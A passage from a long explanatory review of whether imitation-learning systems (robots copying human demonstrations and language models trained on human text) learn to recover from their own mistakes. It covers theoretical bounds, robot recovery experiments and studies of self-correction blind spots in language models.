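Here N is the number of demonstrations, M is the number of candidate policies the learner can choose from, and R is the most reward that a whole run can earn. T does not appear. Suppose a set of accounts earns one point if it is right and nothing otherwise, so that R = 1, and suppose the learner chooses among a million candidate policies. With 14,000 demonstrations and 95% confidence, the imitator's success rate is within about one percentage point of the bookkeeper's, whether the accounts take 100 steps or 10,000. (A real neural network can represent far more than a million policies, so these numbers only illustrate the formula.)

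Foster and colleagues bound the imitator's shortfall using the probability that it disagrees with the demonstrator at least once in a whole run. They assume that every run with a disagreement loses the full reward R. The shortfall stays small because such runs are rare, so the result does not show that the imitator has learned to recover.

The proof doesn't need to cover undemonstrated states because the demonstrator and the imitator are in the same states until the first time they would choose different actions. The probability that they would disagree at least once is therefore the same whichever of them is in control. So recordings of the demonstrator are enough to estimate how often the imitator will leave her path, but not to predict what it will do afterwards.

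The guarantee holds at any task length T only if the chance of a disagreement in a whole run does not grow with T. If disagreements are spread over the run, the per-step error must fall as the task gets longer. This is possible when one rule governs every step, because longer recordings then contain more examples of that rule. If each step needs its own rule, the number of candidate policies grows with the task, and the guarantee again depends on length. It also depends on length if reward builds up at every step, because R then grows with T.

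People don't always act the same way in the same situation, which weakens the guarantee. When a demonstrator's choices vary, the shortfall in general shrinks with the square root of N, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. When reward builds up at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the task's length. Foster and colleagues show that high recoverability reduces this to linear growth, but they too define recoverability by letting the demonstrator act after the wrong action.

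They tested the theory on a simulated walking figure, an Atari game, a car-racing game and a task in which the model has to close open brackets in the right order. In the walking and Atari tasks, the imitator's shortfall did not grow noticeably with the length of the task. In the bracket task it did grow, apparently because longer sequences needed a more complex demonstrator. In every case the demonstrator was a neural network with the same architecture as the imitator, which ensured that the imitator could represent it, but nobody can ensure this when the demonstrator is a human bookkeeper.

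### When the human is outside the model class

The log-loss guarantee assumes realisability, meaning that one of the candidate policies is the demonstrator's own. Bagnell calls such an assumption "generally far too strict". For example, a bookkeeper's choices may depend on subtleties that the network can't represent, or on a phone call that the recording leaves out.

If no candidate policy matches the demonstrator exactly, even the best one will disagree with her at some rate, however many demonstrations are collected. Foster and colleagues show that when this disagreement is measured per step, the loss from ordinary cloning is proportional to R × T. With a remaining error of 0.001, 100 steps and one unit of reward per step, the bound on the loss is about 10, the same as Ross and Bagnell's.

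Foster and colleagues also give a bound for the mismatched case that does not grow with the task length T. It requires some candidate whose entire runs are statistically close to the demonstrator's, which is harder to satisfy on longer tasks. If the best candidate has an independent 0.1% chance of disagreeing with the demonstrator at each step, it disagrees at least once in 10% of 100-step runs and 63% of 1,000-step runs. An imitator of a human is therefore likely to depart from the demonstrator's behavior at some point in a long task, and the outcome depends on what it does next.

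Repairing an error is sometimes easier to learn than avoiding it. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the demonstrator's first action follows a very complicated pattern, but the right response at the second step is simple. A learner that only has recordings must master the complicated pattern and may need an enormous number of recordings to do so. If the learner can question the demonstrator, it can get the first step wrong, ask what to do next, and learn the repair from a few examples. Similarly, a bookkeeper might sort receipts by habits too intricate to copy, while moving a misfiled receipt to the right folder is easy. Foster and colleagues call their example somewhat contrived, but it shows why questioning the demonstrator can help, even though they find that it doesn't generally improve how the shortfall grows with task length.

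### Continuous actions

The guarantees so far apply to discrete choices, such as which key to press. A steering angle or the force in a robot's joint can take any value in a range, and an imitator almost never reproduces such a value exactly. It may steer at 3.01 degrees where the driver steered at 3. A guarantee based on the chance of exact agreement is therefore useless for these actions.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that these small differences can grow exponentially, even in stable systems, where disturbances die out by themselves. Their result concerns imitators whose actions depend smoothly on the current state alone, with any randomness the same in every state. For some tasks in stable systems, the imitator's error in use over T steps is at least a constant times 1.05^T times the smallest error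 achievable on the demonstrator's states. This lower bound stops growing at a ceiling that depends on how smooth the imitator is. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 at 100 steps and about 17,000 at 200.

The proof replaces the two drivers with two machines whose demonstrators produce identical recordings, because neither machine ever drifts sideways in them. With one of the settings that Simchowitz and colleagues allow, each step multiplies any sideways drift by 1.5 + a on the first machine and by a − 0.875 on the second, where a is the strength of the response to the drift. The first demonstrator would use a = −1.5 and the second a = 0.875, each removing the drift in a single step. Either correction would more than double the drift at every step if used on the other machine.

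The imitator has to choose one value of a without knowing which machine it is on. The drift dies out only if the multiplier is between −1 and 1, a range of width 2. The two machines' multipliers always differ by 2.375, so no value of a works for both. With the best compromise, the drift grows by about 19% per step on either machine and is 31 times larger after 20 steps.

Both machines would settle if left alone. On the first, movement in another direction counteracts the drift, but the demonstrator's recorded actions cancel that effect. An imitator that copies these actions accurately therefore removes the natural protection without having learned the correction that should replace it.

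Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a system of this kind. As training went on, the imitator's error on held-out demonstrations fell while its error in use rose. Random actions did better than any of the trained imitators because the stable system absorbed them. Among the trained imitators, those that used action chunking, which means committing to several actions in a row before observing the state again, did best. For those few steps, the imitator can't react to its own drift and make it worse. The system's stability then reduces the drift, but the imitator still hasn't learned how the demonstrator would correct it.

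This way of avoiding exponential error growth is unavailable if the system is unstable without the demonstrator's control. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that for some such systems the error can double at every step, whatever the training method or type of policy, if the learner has only recordings and cannot interact with the system or the demonstrator. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) says the work shows that no change to the learning procedure avoids exponential growth. That is accurate for unstable systems, but for stable ones the proof covers only the smooth, simple imitators described above.

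These results are also worst cases. The walking figure in Foster and colleagues' experiments had continuous actions, but its imitators did not get noticeably worse over longer runs. The exponential result does not apply directly to ledger entries or text, which consist of discrete choices.

Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that if the demonstrator reliably corrects disturbances and her recordings are spread widely enough around her usual path, the extra error from plain behaviour cloning of a smooth policy grows at most roughly linearly with T. Small random disturbances during the demonstrations can provide this spread. The recordings then show which way she corrects a sideways drift, which the two machines' recordings left out. But the spread has to cover the states the imitator will reach, and small disturbances to a bookkeeper's typing would not produce an invented supplier.

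## Do robots trained on human demonstrations recover from their own mistakes?

Robots trained only on successful demonstrations seldom recover when something goes wrong. They do much better when people also demonstrate recoveries, particularly from the kinds of failure the robots themselves reach. There is much less evidence that they can recover from new kinds of failure, because most experiments test failures like those in training.

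Robots allow a more direct test than language models do. Engineers can see a mistake, such as a dropped shirt or a misplaced lid, put the robot back in the same position as often as they like, and search the demonstrations for similar situations.

### Manufacturing mistakes

Early self-driving researchers had few demonstrations of recovery to train on. In the late 1980s, Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN, a small neural network that learned to steer a van from camera images by copying a human driver. A good driver stays near the middle of the road, so the recordings rarely showed how to steer back from the edge. If the driver had swerved on purpose to demonstrate recovery, the network would have learned to swerve too, unless someone stopped the recording during each swerve. In later versions, Pomerleau instead used software to shift each image so that it showed the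 road as seen from an off-course van, and paired it with the steering that would bring the van back.

In 2016 Mariusz Bojarski and colleagues at Nvidia did much the same with extra cameras, one on each side of the main one. The left camera recorded roughly the view the main camera would have had if the car had drifted left, so they paired its images with a steering command adjusted to the right.

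In both systems, engineers used geometry to calculate the corrective steering, so the vehicles could steer back without having inherited that skill from the driver. Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *CCIL* that such methods need prior knowledge of how the right action changes with the situation. That knowledge is easy to write down for a car half a metre too far left, but nobody has a formula for handling a crumpled shirt.

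DART (2017), a method developed by Michael Laskey and colleagues, gets corrections from the demonstrator herself by adding random disturbances to her commands while she demonstrates. The robot strays a little, she brings it back, and the recording shows how. DART sets the size of the disturbances to match the errors the imitator is likely to make. The disturbances give the recordings the spread that Simchowitz and colleagues' more favourable result requires, but small disturbances are unlikely to make a gripper pick up two boxes instead of one.

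### Recover, then correct

Even large collections of demonstrations contain few recoveries. In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined a 1% sample of DROID, a widely used public collection of robot demonstrations. Only 3.68% of the episodes contained a recovery, which they define as movement that returns the robot to a situation from earlier in the task. Corrections, which continue the task from wherever things went wrong, appeared in 16.58% of the episodes.

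Their method, RaC, adds many more of both. People first demonstrate a task by moving two robot arms with hand-held controllers, and an imitator learns from these demonstrations. The imitator then attempts the task while a person watches and takes over when failure seems imminent. The person follows two rules:

1. Take the robot back to a familiar situation, then complete the current part of the task from there.
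2. End the attempt after that, so that the data do not fill up with later stages that start from situations the person and the robot produced together.

If the robot fails to scoop up a burger with a spatula, for example, a person takes control, moves the spatula back to where the scooping began and scoops again. The engineers add these takeovers to the data, retrain the robot, still by plain imitation, and repeat. The procedure resembles DAgger, except that the person takes control of the robot instead of labelling its states.

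Hu and colleagues argue that a robot can learn to return to an earlier position more easily than it can learn to finish the task, because returning takes less precision. A shirt can lie on the table in many acceptable ways before the robot hangs it, but only a few final positions count as hung. Returning also gives the robot another try. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success and the robot can always get back to the start, three attempts give it an 87.5% chance, assuming the attempts fail independently. They may not, because a robot that misjudges where the collar is may miss it in the same way every time.

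The three physical tasks were hanging a shirt, sealing an airtight container and packing a takeaway box. Each has at least five stages, and a failure at one stage usually prevents the next. The shirt-hanging robot completed the whole task in 78.3% of 60 trials after training on 5 hours of data. Hu and colleagues compare this with two earlier systems from other teams, which reached 75.0% with about 89 hours of full demonstrations and about 63.6% with 116 hours plus other kinds of data.

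RaC's success rate is not clearly better than the earlier 75.0%, since 47 successes in 60 trials are compatible with a true rate between about 66% and 87%. Its advantage is that it used less data, though this comparison is loose because the teams used different robots and models. On their own robot, Hu and colleagues report that RaC needed at most half as much data as training on full demonstrations alone. Because of the cost, they tested this on only one physical task, shirt hanging. RaC's training data also included runs the robot had completed unaided, which did not count towards the budget for human data.

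RaC also did better than a version of DAgger in which people took over without following RaC's two rules. Those people mostly made corrections and rarely moved the robot back. Both methods used the same amount of human data, so the improvement probably came from what people did when they took over.

As training went on, the robots made more recovery movements and succeeded more often. Hu and colleagues found a strong linear relationship between the two, but they compared averages from successive rounds of training. Each later round also had more data, so the correlation can't show how much the recoveries contributed. Run lengths in a simulated assembly task also suggest that recoveries helped. Successful runs lasted longest with RaC, as one would expect from a robot that retries. A robot trained on full demonstrations usually succeeded quickly or not at all. In one unusually long run, it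 kept pressing a part with excessive force, without backing off, until the part went in.

RaC addresses undemonstrated states by having a person take over after the robot's mistakes and demonstrate what to do, which adds those states to the training data. By the final trials the robots had been through six to ten rounds of this, so their training had probably covered most of their common failures. The success rates don't separate familiar failures from new ones. They show that people can teach recovery through imitation, which is different from a robot learning it from demonstrations of competent work.

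### Recovery from staged failures

Teaching recovery on a robot is slow because someone has to produce a failure, check it, guide the robot through the repair and reset the equipment. In *EgoRecovery*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead filmed people doing the repairs with their own hands, from the person's viewpoint. Each person arranged the objects as if the task had gone wrong, recorded a short recovery and moved on to the next failure. This produced 516.5 usable recoveries per operator hour, 10.5 times the 49.0 produced by people controlling a robot. Most of the advantage comes from working by hand, since ordinary successful demonstrations were also about eight times faster to collect that way.

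A human hand doesn't move like a robot's gripper, so the robot cannot simply copy film of a person recovering from a mistake. Ge and colleagues reduce each human recovery to four numbers that describe how much corrective movement remains and how it is spread over the next moments, but not its direction. The robot learns the direction and how to handle contact from a smaller set of recoveries recorded on the robot itself. A separate part of the network, called the gate, estimates whether the robot currently needs to recover.

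Researchers tested robots on four tabletop tasks: putting a brush in a cup, sweeping a table, placing a round disk and stacking cubes. Each robot made 80 attempts from normal starting positions and 80 from failures the researchers had set up. All the robots learned from 50 successful robot demonstrations, and the table shows how different additions affected the results.

| Added to the 50 robot successes | Success from a normal start | Success from a failure |
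|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.5% | 0% |
| 300 human successes | 45.0% | 0% |
| 300 human recoveries | 42.5% | 8.8% |
| 50 robot recoveries | 56.3% | 52.5% |
| 50 robot recoveries, 300 human successes | 63.8% | 65.0% |
| 50 robot recoveries, 300 human recoveries, simply mixed | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| The same data, with the full method | 80.0% | 85.0% |

The first two rows are the clearest evidence here that robots don't automatically inherit error recovery from the people they imitate. The demonstrators could plainly recover from such failures, since other people recorded hundreds of examples, but robots trained only on successful demonstrations never recovered in 160 attempts. Part of the reason is that these robots imitated poorly even from a normal start. Still, if the robot in the first row had repaired every failure and then done as well as it usually did, it would have completed about 30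 of its 80 attempts instead of none.

Adding human successes made the robots somewhat better at the ordinary task but no better at recovering, while adding 50 robot recoveries did improve recovery. Human recoveries helped little until the training data also included some robot recoveries to connect them to. After that, adding human recoveries helped more than spending the same effort on collecting extra robot recoveries. Ge and colleagues counted ten human recoveries as taking the same effort as one robot recovery. For equal effort, 80 robot recoveries gave a 60.0% success rate in recovering from failures, and 50 robot plus 300 human recoveries gave 85.0%.

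Ge and colleagues drew the test failures at random from the same family as the training failures, but with the objects in different positions. A robot that had learned to pull back and realign a brush therefore faced other misaligned brushes. They limit their claims accordingly, saying that human recoveries do not replace robot data for "qualitatively new recovery skills".

Another difficulty is that people chose these failures, which may not match the mistakes a trained robot actually makes. Hu and colleagues had decided against staging failures for RaC for this reason. In runs from normal starts, where any mistakes are the robot's own, the success rate rose from 37.5% to 80.0%, which suggests that the staged recoveries helped with real mistakes too. However, every recovery episode continues with ordinary work after the repair, so the robot also got more practice at the task itself.

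### Copying the mistake along with the repair

Ordinary recordings also include the demonstrator's mistakes. When a demonstrator slips and then recovers, plain behaviour cloning trains the robot to reproduce the slip as well as the recovery. RaC avoids this by training only on the person's movements and on whole runs the robot completed by itself. It leaves out what the robot did before the person took over, so the robot learns the repair without learning the mistake that led to it. A recording of a bookkeeper at work would need similar editing, and somebody would have to know which of her entries were wrong.

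In *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, Sagheb and Losey (2025) trained robots on demonstrations that included people's mistakes. Twenty people each used a joystick to make a robot arm play air hockey for two minutes. They sometimes missed the puck or hit it off-centre, and those movements stayed in the training data. Sagheb and Losey's method treats each recorded action as the action the person intended plus an error. During training, it can replace a recorded action with a nearby one when that makes the overall pattern simpler and more consistent. Robots trained this way hit the puck more often than robots trained by plain cloning on the same data.

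This is indirect evidence that plain cloning copies mistakes. The data came from twenty people with different habits, and the robots learned from only 10 to 160 seconds of play at a time, so some of the improvement may have come from smoothing out these differences or making better use of scarce data. The experiment also did not test whether the robots recovered from mistakes.

The method can only correct actions that are already close to the right one. Its designers have to limit how far training may move an action, and in simulations performance fell again when they set this limit too high. The method also assumes that the demonstrators share the right goal, so it would not correct a planning mistake that they all make, such as the bookkeeper's insurance entry.

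### Recovering when nothing is wrong

A robot can also learn the movements of a recovery without learning when to make them. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) noticed that robots trained on people's corrections sometimes performed a recovery during runs that were going well. They counted a recovery as unnecessary if the robot had made no error and the state of the task did not require a recovery.

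To find out where these movements came from, they collected corrections in two ways. In reactive collection, the operator watched the robot and took over when an error happened or seemed likely. In proactive collection, the operator wore a headset that showed the robot's planned path for the next 1.5 seconds and took over before a mistake could happen. Reactive recordings therefore contain many movements back from an error, while proactive ones mostly show the task done properly.

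The robots performed four tasks, such as folding a towel or putting a lemon in a drawer, with three amounts of ordinary demonstration data for each. Jiang and colleagues examined 120 successful runs for each kind of correction. The robots made 214 unnecessary recoveries after plain imitation of reactive corrections, compared with 21 after proactive corrections.

Robots tended to make more unnecessary recoveries when corrections made up more of the training data. In the lemon task, ten runs contained 24 unnecessary recoveries when reactive corrections made up 23% of the training frames, and 10 when they made up 6%. But it mattered most whether the corrections themselves contained movements back from an error. In the towel task, corrections made up about 40% of the training frames under both methods, yet ten runs contained 24 unnecessary recoveries after training on reactive corrections and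 none after training on proactive ones.

These robots had partly learned to repair mistakes but could not reliably detect them. An imitator of the bookkeeper would have the same fault if it searched for swapped digits in accounts that already balanced. Jiang and colleagues counted only successful runs, 120 in all, so their figures can't show how often an unnecessary recovery makes a run fail.

Ge and colleagues address the same problem by training their gate separately to detect when recovery is needed. People marked where each recovery ended and ordinary work resumed, and the gate learned to distinguish the two from those labels. When they kept the recovery signal on all the time, the success rate for normal starts fell from 80.0% to 70.0%, and the rate for starts from a failure fell from 85.0% to 70.0%. The timing of recovery therefore mattered in both situations, and this robot learned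 it from labels that a recording of ordinary work would not contain.

Removing recoveries from the data is not a good solution either. With plain imitation, robots trained on proactive corrections did better than those trained on reactive ones on two tasks, worse on one and equally well on one. A mixture of two proactive and three reactive episodes did better than five episodes of either kind on all four tasks, reaching 60% in the lemon task compared with 36% and 20%. Each figure comes from only 25 runs, so the exact size of the differences is uncertain. The results suggest that robots need some examples of recovery and enough examples of similar situations where no recovery is needed.

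Jiang and colleagues got higher success rates by training the robot to prefer what the person did over the movement it had been about to make, in addition to imitating the person. Across tasks and amounts of data, their full method averaged 70.3% success, compared with 44.0% for plain imitation of reactive corrections, but the two differed in both the corrections and the training method. With the same corrections, the new training method helped on three of the four tasks and made no difference on the fourth. It used what the robot would have done wrong in the same situation, which a recording of a demonstrator alone cannot show.

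### Recovery that nobody demonstrated

Two methods use only successful demonstrations to try to teach robots to recover from mistakes. They come closest to testing whether a robot can return from states its demonstrators never reached, though both do more than copy the demonstrations.

The first, CCIL, relies on the fact that small changes in a physical situation usually have small effects. Ke and colleagues use the demonstrations to train a model that predicts what each action does, and they train its predictions to change smoothly as the situation changes. They then use the model to find states just outside the demonstrations and actions that would lead back to a demonstrated state. The imitator learns from both these invented examples and the real ones. They tested the method on 14 simulated tasks, including drone flying and walking, and report that it made imitators more robust to disturbances.

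These recoveries are new, but they are limited because the model is reliable only near the demonstrations and where the effects of actions change gradually. When a gripper touches or releases an object, a tiny difference in position can change the outcome completely, so the method discards those situations. Many failures in tasks such as hanging a shirt happen at these moments.

The second method, called RECO, can recover from farther off the demonstrated route. *Abstraction-Guided Policy Recovery from Expert Demonstrations*, by Ponnambalam, Oliehoek and Spaan, describes a taxi on a small grid that has to collect a passenger and deliver them to a destination. If the taxi ends up on a square that no demonstration of its current trip includes, demonstrations of other trips may still have passed through that square. RECO temporarily ignores the passenger and the destination, uses the moves from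 those other trips to get back onto a route demonstrated for the current trip, and then carries on as usual.

In this experiment, an ordinary imitator requested help whenever it reached an unknown state. After 150 demonstrations, it still requested help in 60% of test runs. The best version of RECO needed almost no help after about 80 demonstrations, and performed nearly as well as the expert.

Ponnambalam and colleagues also built a simulated navigation task in which they deliberately left part of the space out of the demonstrations. The demonstrations always started on the same side of the map as the goal, while test runs could start anywhere, including in states missing from the training data. Given enough demonstrations, RECO did better than plain imitation. When the demonstrations could also start anywhere, plain imitation eventually came close to the expert and RECO had no noticeable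 advantage.

RECO recovers from states its demonstrations did not cover, but the demonstrators were computer programs rather than people, and the recoveries did not come from imitation. RECO uses the demonstrations to build a simplified model of the environment, then finds a way back by planning or by trial and error inside that model. This is consistent with Rajaraman and colleagues' result for learners that know what state each action leads to.

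A person also has to decide which details RECO may ignore. The passenger's location doesn't affect how the taxi moves, so RECO can safely ignore it. But if RECO tracked the taxi's east–west position and ignored its north–south position, its model would be wrong wherever a wall blocks the way. In the bookkeeping job, the corresponding step would be to treat an invented supplier as a duplicate record, a kind of record the bookkeeper has often deleted. That works only if no payment has gone out in the supplier's name, and someone would have to know in advance that payments matter.

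## Do language models trained on human text repair their own mistakes?

Language models usually drift back to fluent writing after a garbled opening. They are much worse at correcting a false statement in their own answer, although many of them correct the same statement when a user makes it. Most of these tests use errors that researchers planted. In the few tests on errors the models had made themselves, small models corrected at most about one in ten, even when the error appeared to come from a user.

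### Do errors pile up as a model writes?

In the 2010s, many researchers believed that teacher forcing made a model's text deteriorate as it wrote. A model trained this way learns to continue correct text, so its own slightly odd words might lead it to write odder ones. They called this problem exposure bias and designed many alternative training methods to avoid it. *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) pointed out that hardly anyone had measured how much harm it did.

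Researchers trained language models on Wikipedia articles and had them continue openings written by a person or by the model itself. If a model's own words made its later writing worse, it should write better after a person's opening than after its own, and the difference should grow with the length of the opening. With openings of 20 to 60 words, the difference was about 1% or less on scores for resemblance to real text and variety of wording, and it did not clearly grow with length. Paid raters also saw little difference. On a scale from 0 to 5, they gave the continuations 3.74 after a person's 20-word opening and 3.72 after the model's own, and 3.61 and 3.59 for 60-word openings.

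When He and colleagues shuffled the words of a human-written opening, the model's continuation resembled real text less, and the effect was larger for longer openings. The model's text scored 5.9% higher for resemblance to real text after an intact 20-word opening than after a shuffled one, and 10.2% higher with 60 words. But the damage faded if the model wrote for a while before they scored its text. They called this self-recovery and suggested that it might be what keeps errors from accumulating.

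Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) reached the opposite conclusion in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*. They treated a language model as an imitator of the people who wrote its training text, which makes teacher forcing a form of behaviour cloning. By Ross and Bagnell's reasoning, if the average error per token is e in contexts that people wrote, the total error over T tokens should lie between eT, if errors don't accumulate, and eT² in the worst case.

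To find out where real text falls in that range, they needed to know what a human writer would have put next in contexts that no human had written. They used a stand-in, a version of the small language model GPT-2 with extra training on Wikipedia articles. Ordinary GPT-2 then continued 20,000 openings of 50 tokens each, up to a length of 512 tokens. At each step, the error was the average of

log(o(w) / p(w))

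where o(w) is the probability that the stand-in gives to the next token w, and p(w) is the probability that GPT-2 gives to it. The average is over the tokens the stand-in would choose, and the error is zero when the two models agree completely.

The total error grew almost in proportion to the square of the length. When GPT-2 always chose its most likely next token, the total was 61% higher than it would have been without accumulation. The excess was 39% when it drew tokens at random according to their probabilities, and 25% with extra randomness. The model and its error in human-written contexts were the same each time, so the differences came from the contexts it generated. In one example, GPT-2 always chose the most likely token and got stuck repeating "The blockade was broken on 23 December by the British and the Americans."

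The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Arora and colleagues found that the excess grew approximately in proportion to length, so an excess of 39% at 512 tokens would be about 5% at 60 tokens, roughly the length of the longest openings in He and colleagues' main tests. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and measures. The accumulation was also far below the worst case. At 512 tokens, the measured total error was 1.2 to 1.7 times what it would be without accumulation, while the quadratic bound allows 512 times.

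The stand-in is a weak point in this experiment because it also learned by teacher forcing, so in an unfamiliar context, a disagreement between the two models doesn't show which one is wrong.

### Fluent text is not a repair

Neither experiment tested whether a model corrects a false step. In their experiment, He and colleagues scored the wording of the text, not its truth. After an opening of random words, one of their models returned to grammatical sentences and reported that a politician had died of "mild cancer of the left foot". They acknowledge that a model that ignored all the preceding text would easily pass their test, although it could not repair anything.

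Suppose the bookkeeping imitator invents a supplier, posts six invoices to it and then resumes entering real invoices in the right columns. Its next twenty entries look normal, so a test that scored only those entries would count this as a recovery. But the invented supplier is still in the accounts, and every total that includes it is wrong. To repair the error, the imitator would have to go back and correct the false entries.

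Arora and colleagues' measure can also miss mistakes. If GPT-2 writes a false date and the stand-in model would continue from that date in the same way, the measured error is zero. A false statement is also harder to spot than a shuffled sentence because it looks like ordinary text. Self-recovery is still useful evidence that a model can get from very unusual text back to familiar text, but a model can do that without correcting the mistake.

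### Early tests of self-correction

In 2023 Muru Zhang and colleagues described hallucination snowballing. According to Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), they showed that after a model presents a false statement as fact (a hallucination), its later text tends to be consistent with that statement. Tsui found a related effect across many models, which were much less likely to correct their own errors after committing to a final answer than before.

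Other researchers asked models to review their answers and improve them. Some early successes, by Geunwoo Kim and colleagues and by Noah Shinn and colleagues, relied on information about whether the answer was right, so the model could keep trying until it was. Jie Huang and colleagues (2024) found that models had only a limited ability to correct their reasoning without such help. Gladys Tyen and colleagues (2024) attributed this weakness to trouble finding errors, since models could often correct an error once told where it was.

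Later work qualified these negative results. Tsui reports that Aviral Kumar and colleagues used trial-and-error training to produce models that improved their answers without outside feedback. Tsui's experiments show that even ordinary models can often find an error without being told where it is, as long as it appears in someone else's words.

### The same error in two places

Tsui tested this by putting the same error in two places. In one version, a user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the model continues from the start of its own reply, which gives the answer as 3. Neither version includes an instruction to look for errors.

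The benchmark has three sets of problems:

- 286 trivial questions, such as simple sums and which letter comes after A, with a wrong answer;
- 1,313 school mathematics problems, in which another AI model inserted one mistake into the working, such as a misreading, a bad plan or a slip in calculation, and followed it through to a wrong answer;
- 448 harder mathematics problems, with wrong solutions that another AI model had produced in earlier research.

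In the main tests on the two mathematics sets, the planted text ends before the final answer, so the model can still change course. Tsui tested fourteen openly available models that were not trained, or not set, to reason at length before answering. An AI judge compared the final answers with the correct ones. On a sample of 238 answers, this judge and two others all agreed 95% of the time.

The blind spot measures how much less often a model corrects the error when it appears in its own answer:

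blind spot = 1 − (correction rate in own answer) / (correction rate in user's message)

The blind spot is 0 for a model that corrects its own errors as often as the user's, and 1 for a model that corrects only the user's. On the school problems, the fourteen models corrected an average of 18.3% of the errors in their own answers and 88.1% of the errors in the user's message, which gives a blind spot of 0.79. The average blind spot across all models and problems was 0.645.

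| Where the error is, and what follows it | Trivial questions | School mathematics | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
| Own answer | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Own answer, then "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| Own answer, then "But" | 92.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| Own answer, then "However" | 89.7% | 60.2% | 43.8% |

Correction rates varied widely between models. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own answers, while two of the Qwen3 models corrected 0.4%. Letting models write four times as much on the harder problems barely changed how many of their own errors they corrected, so lack of space does not explain the result.

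Tsui's 2026 revision adds two commercial models. Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 99.7% of the trivial errors in the user's message but only 42.7% of those in its own answer. On the school problems, it corrected 97.4% of the errors in the user's message and 65.5% of those in its own answer. The gap also appeared in tasks other than mathematics, such as tracking objects that people swap.

The two versions contain the same words but set slightly different tasks. A user who asks a question and then answers it seems to want a response to that answer, which invites the model to check it. When the answer is already in the model's own reply, the reply looks finished, and several models that did badly often added nothing. Tsui counted each of these empty continuations as a failure to correct. Some of the measured blind spot may therefore come from models ending their replies too early, rather than continuing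 and overlooking the error.

### What "Wait" does

Tsui next added the word "Wait" after the planted error in the model's own answer and let the model continue. This cut the average blind spot by 89.3% without further training. On the trivial questions, models then corrected slightly more of their own errors than of the user's.

A single word could not have taught the models arithmetic, so they already had much of the ability to fix these errors but often failed to start checking. They used words that signal a change of course, such as "wait", "but", "no" and "hold on", more often when the error was in the user's message than when it was in their own answer. These words were 179.5% more common in one mathematics set and 73.6% more common in the other.

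"Wait" worked better than "But" or "However" in all three sets. Tsui suggests that writers usually use "wait" before rechecking what they have just written, but often use the other two only to introduce a contrast. All three words helped less on the harder problems, where finding the mistake may take several attempts.

In this experiment, the researcher knew there was an error and put "Wait" immediately after it, but an imitator working alone has to decide when to stop and check. Every problem in the benchmark contains an error, so the scores don't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer. Jiang and colleagues' robots had a similar fault, performing recoveries in runs that were going well.

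Reasoning models, which are trained to write out long reasoning before they answer, had small blind spots or none, and some corrected their own errors more often than the user's. The Qwen3 models can run with or without this reasoning. Averaged over the three sets, Qwen3-14B corrected about 12% of its own planted errors without it and 84% with it. Adding "Wait" with the reasoning turned off raised the rate to 88%. When the reasoning model QwQ-32B corrected an error in the mathematics sets, its first word was "Wait" about three quarters of the time.

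### Are polished demonstrations to blame?

Tsui argues that the blind spot comes from training on polished human demonstrations. If example answers almost never show a mistake followed by a correction, a model learns to write answers that don't either. Such examples would not meet the second condition for inheritance, that the recordings show recovery. This would explain why a model can have the skill of correcting mistakes without using it on its own answers.

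To test the idea, Tsui counted correction words in eight collections of example answers that developers use for fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In five ordinary collections, the median answer contained none, and about 5% to 10% of answers contained any. In two collections of traces from reasoning models (written records of a model working through a problem), the median trace contained 30 in one collection and 170 in the other.

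These counts are suggestive, but they don't show that human demonstrations are the cause. Only one of the five ordinary collections, OpenAssistant, was written entirely by people. Others include AI-written answers and have just as few correction words. Tsui replies that these models had learned from human feedback and so passed on a human preference for polished answers. That is plausible, but it would make what people reward a cause as well as what they demonstrate.

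Correction words are also a crude measure. "But" and "however" often have nothing to do with an error, and a long trace has more room for them than a short answer. A third collection of reasoning-model traces, s1K-1.1, had a median of zero correction words, although the model its creators trained on such traces needed an added "Wait" to keep working.

The counts don't cover pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict ordinary text. All fourteen models had also been fine-tuned as assistants, so none was a pure imitator of human writing. A model that has only been pretrained might have a smaller blind spot, because forum arguments and interview transcripts contain people correcting themselves, but it might also have a larger one. Comparing the same model before and after fine-tuning would help separate the effects of the two stages.

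Comparing models trained on different examples gives stronger evidence than counting words. The 2026 revision tested two Llama models of the same size. When tracking swapped objects, Llama 3.3 70B corrected 93.1% of the errors in the user's message but 12.7% of those in its own answer. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which had learned from examples that include errors and corrections, corrected 97.3% of the user's errors and 95.0% of its own. In a logic task, it still corrected fewer of its own errors (69.4%) than of the user's (90.5%).

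Training examples can therefore strongly affect whether a model corrects its own text. But the second model learned from an AI model's traces, so the comparison doesn't show that recordings of people would contain enough corrections to have the same effect. Tsui attributes the corrections in such traces to trial-and-error training.

A network represents a text as long lists of numbers. In an experiment in the 2026 revision, Tsui found a direction in these numbers associated with whether the text is on the user's or the model's side of the conversation. Shifting the numbers along this direction made two small models correct more of the errors in their own answers. On the school problems, Qwen2.5-7B's correction rate rose from 19.0% to 60.8% with the strongest shift, while a shift of the same size in a random direction left it at 19.2%. Llama 3.1 8B's rate rose from 1.9% to 31.4%, compared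 with 2.8% for the random shift. A direction calculated from the school problems also worked on the other sets, except for Qwen on the trivial questions, where its blind spot was already small.

This is good evidence that a model's internal record of who wrote the text affects whether it corrects an error. It doesn't show how the model came to treat the user's errors and its own differently. The model could have learned this from polished examples or from the general pattern of assistant conversations, in which the assistant often corrects the user and seldom itself.

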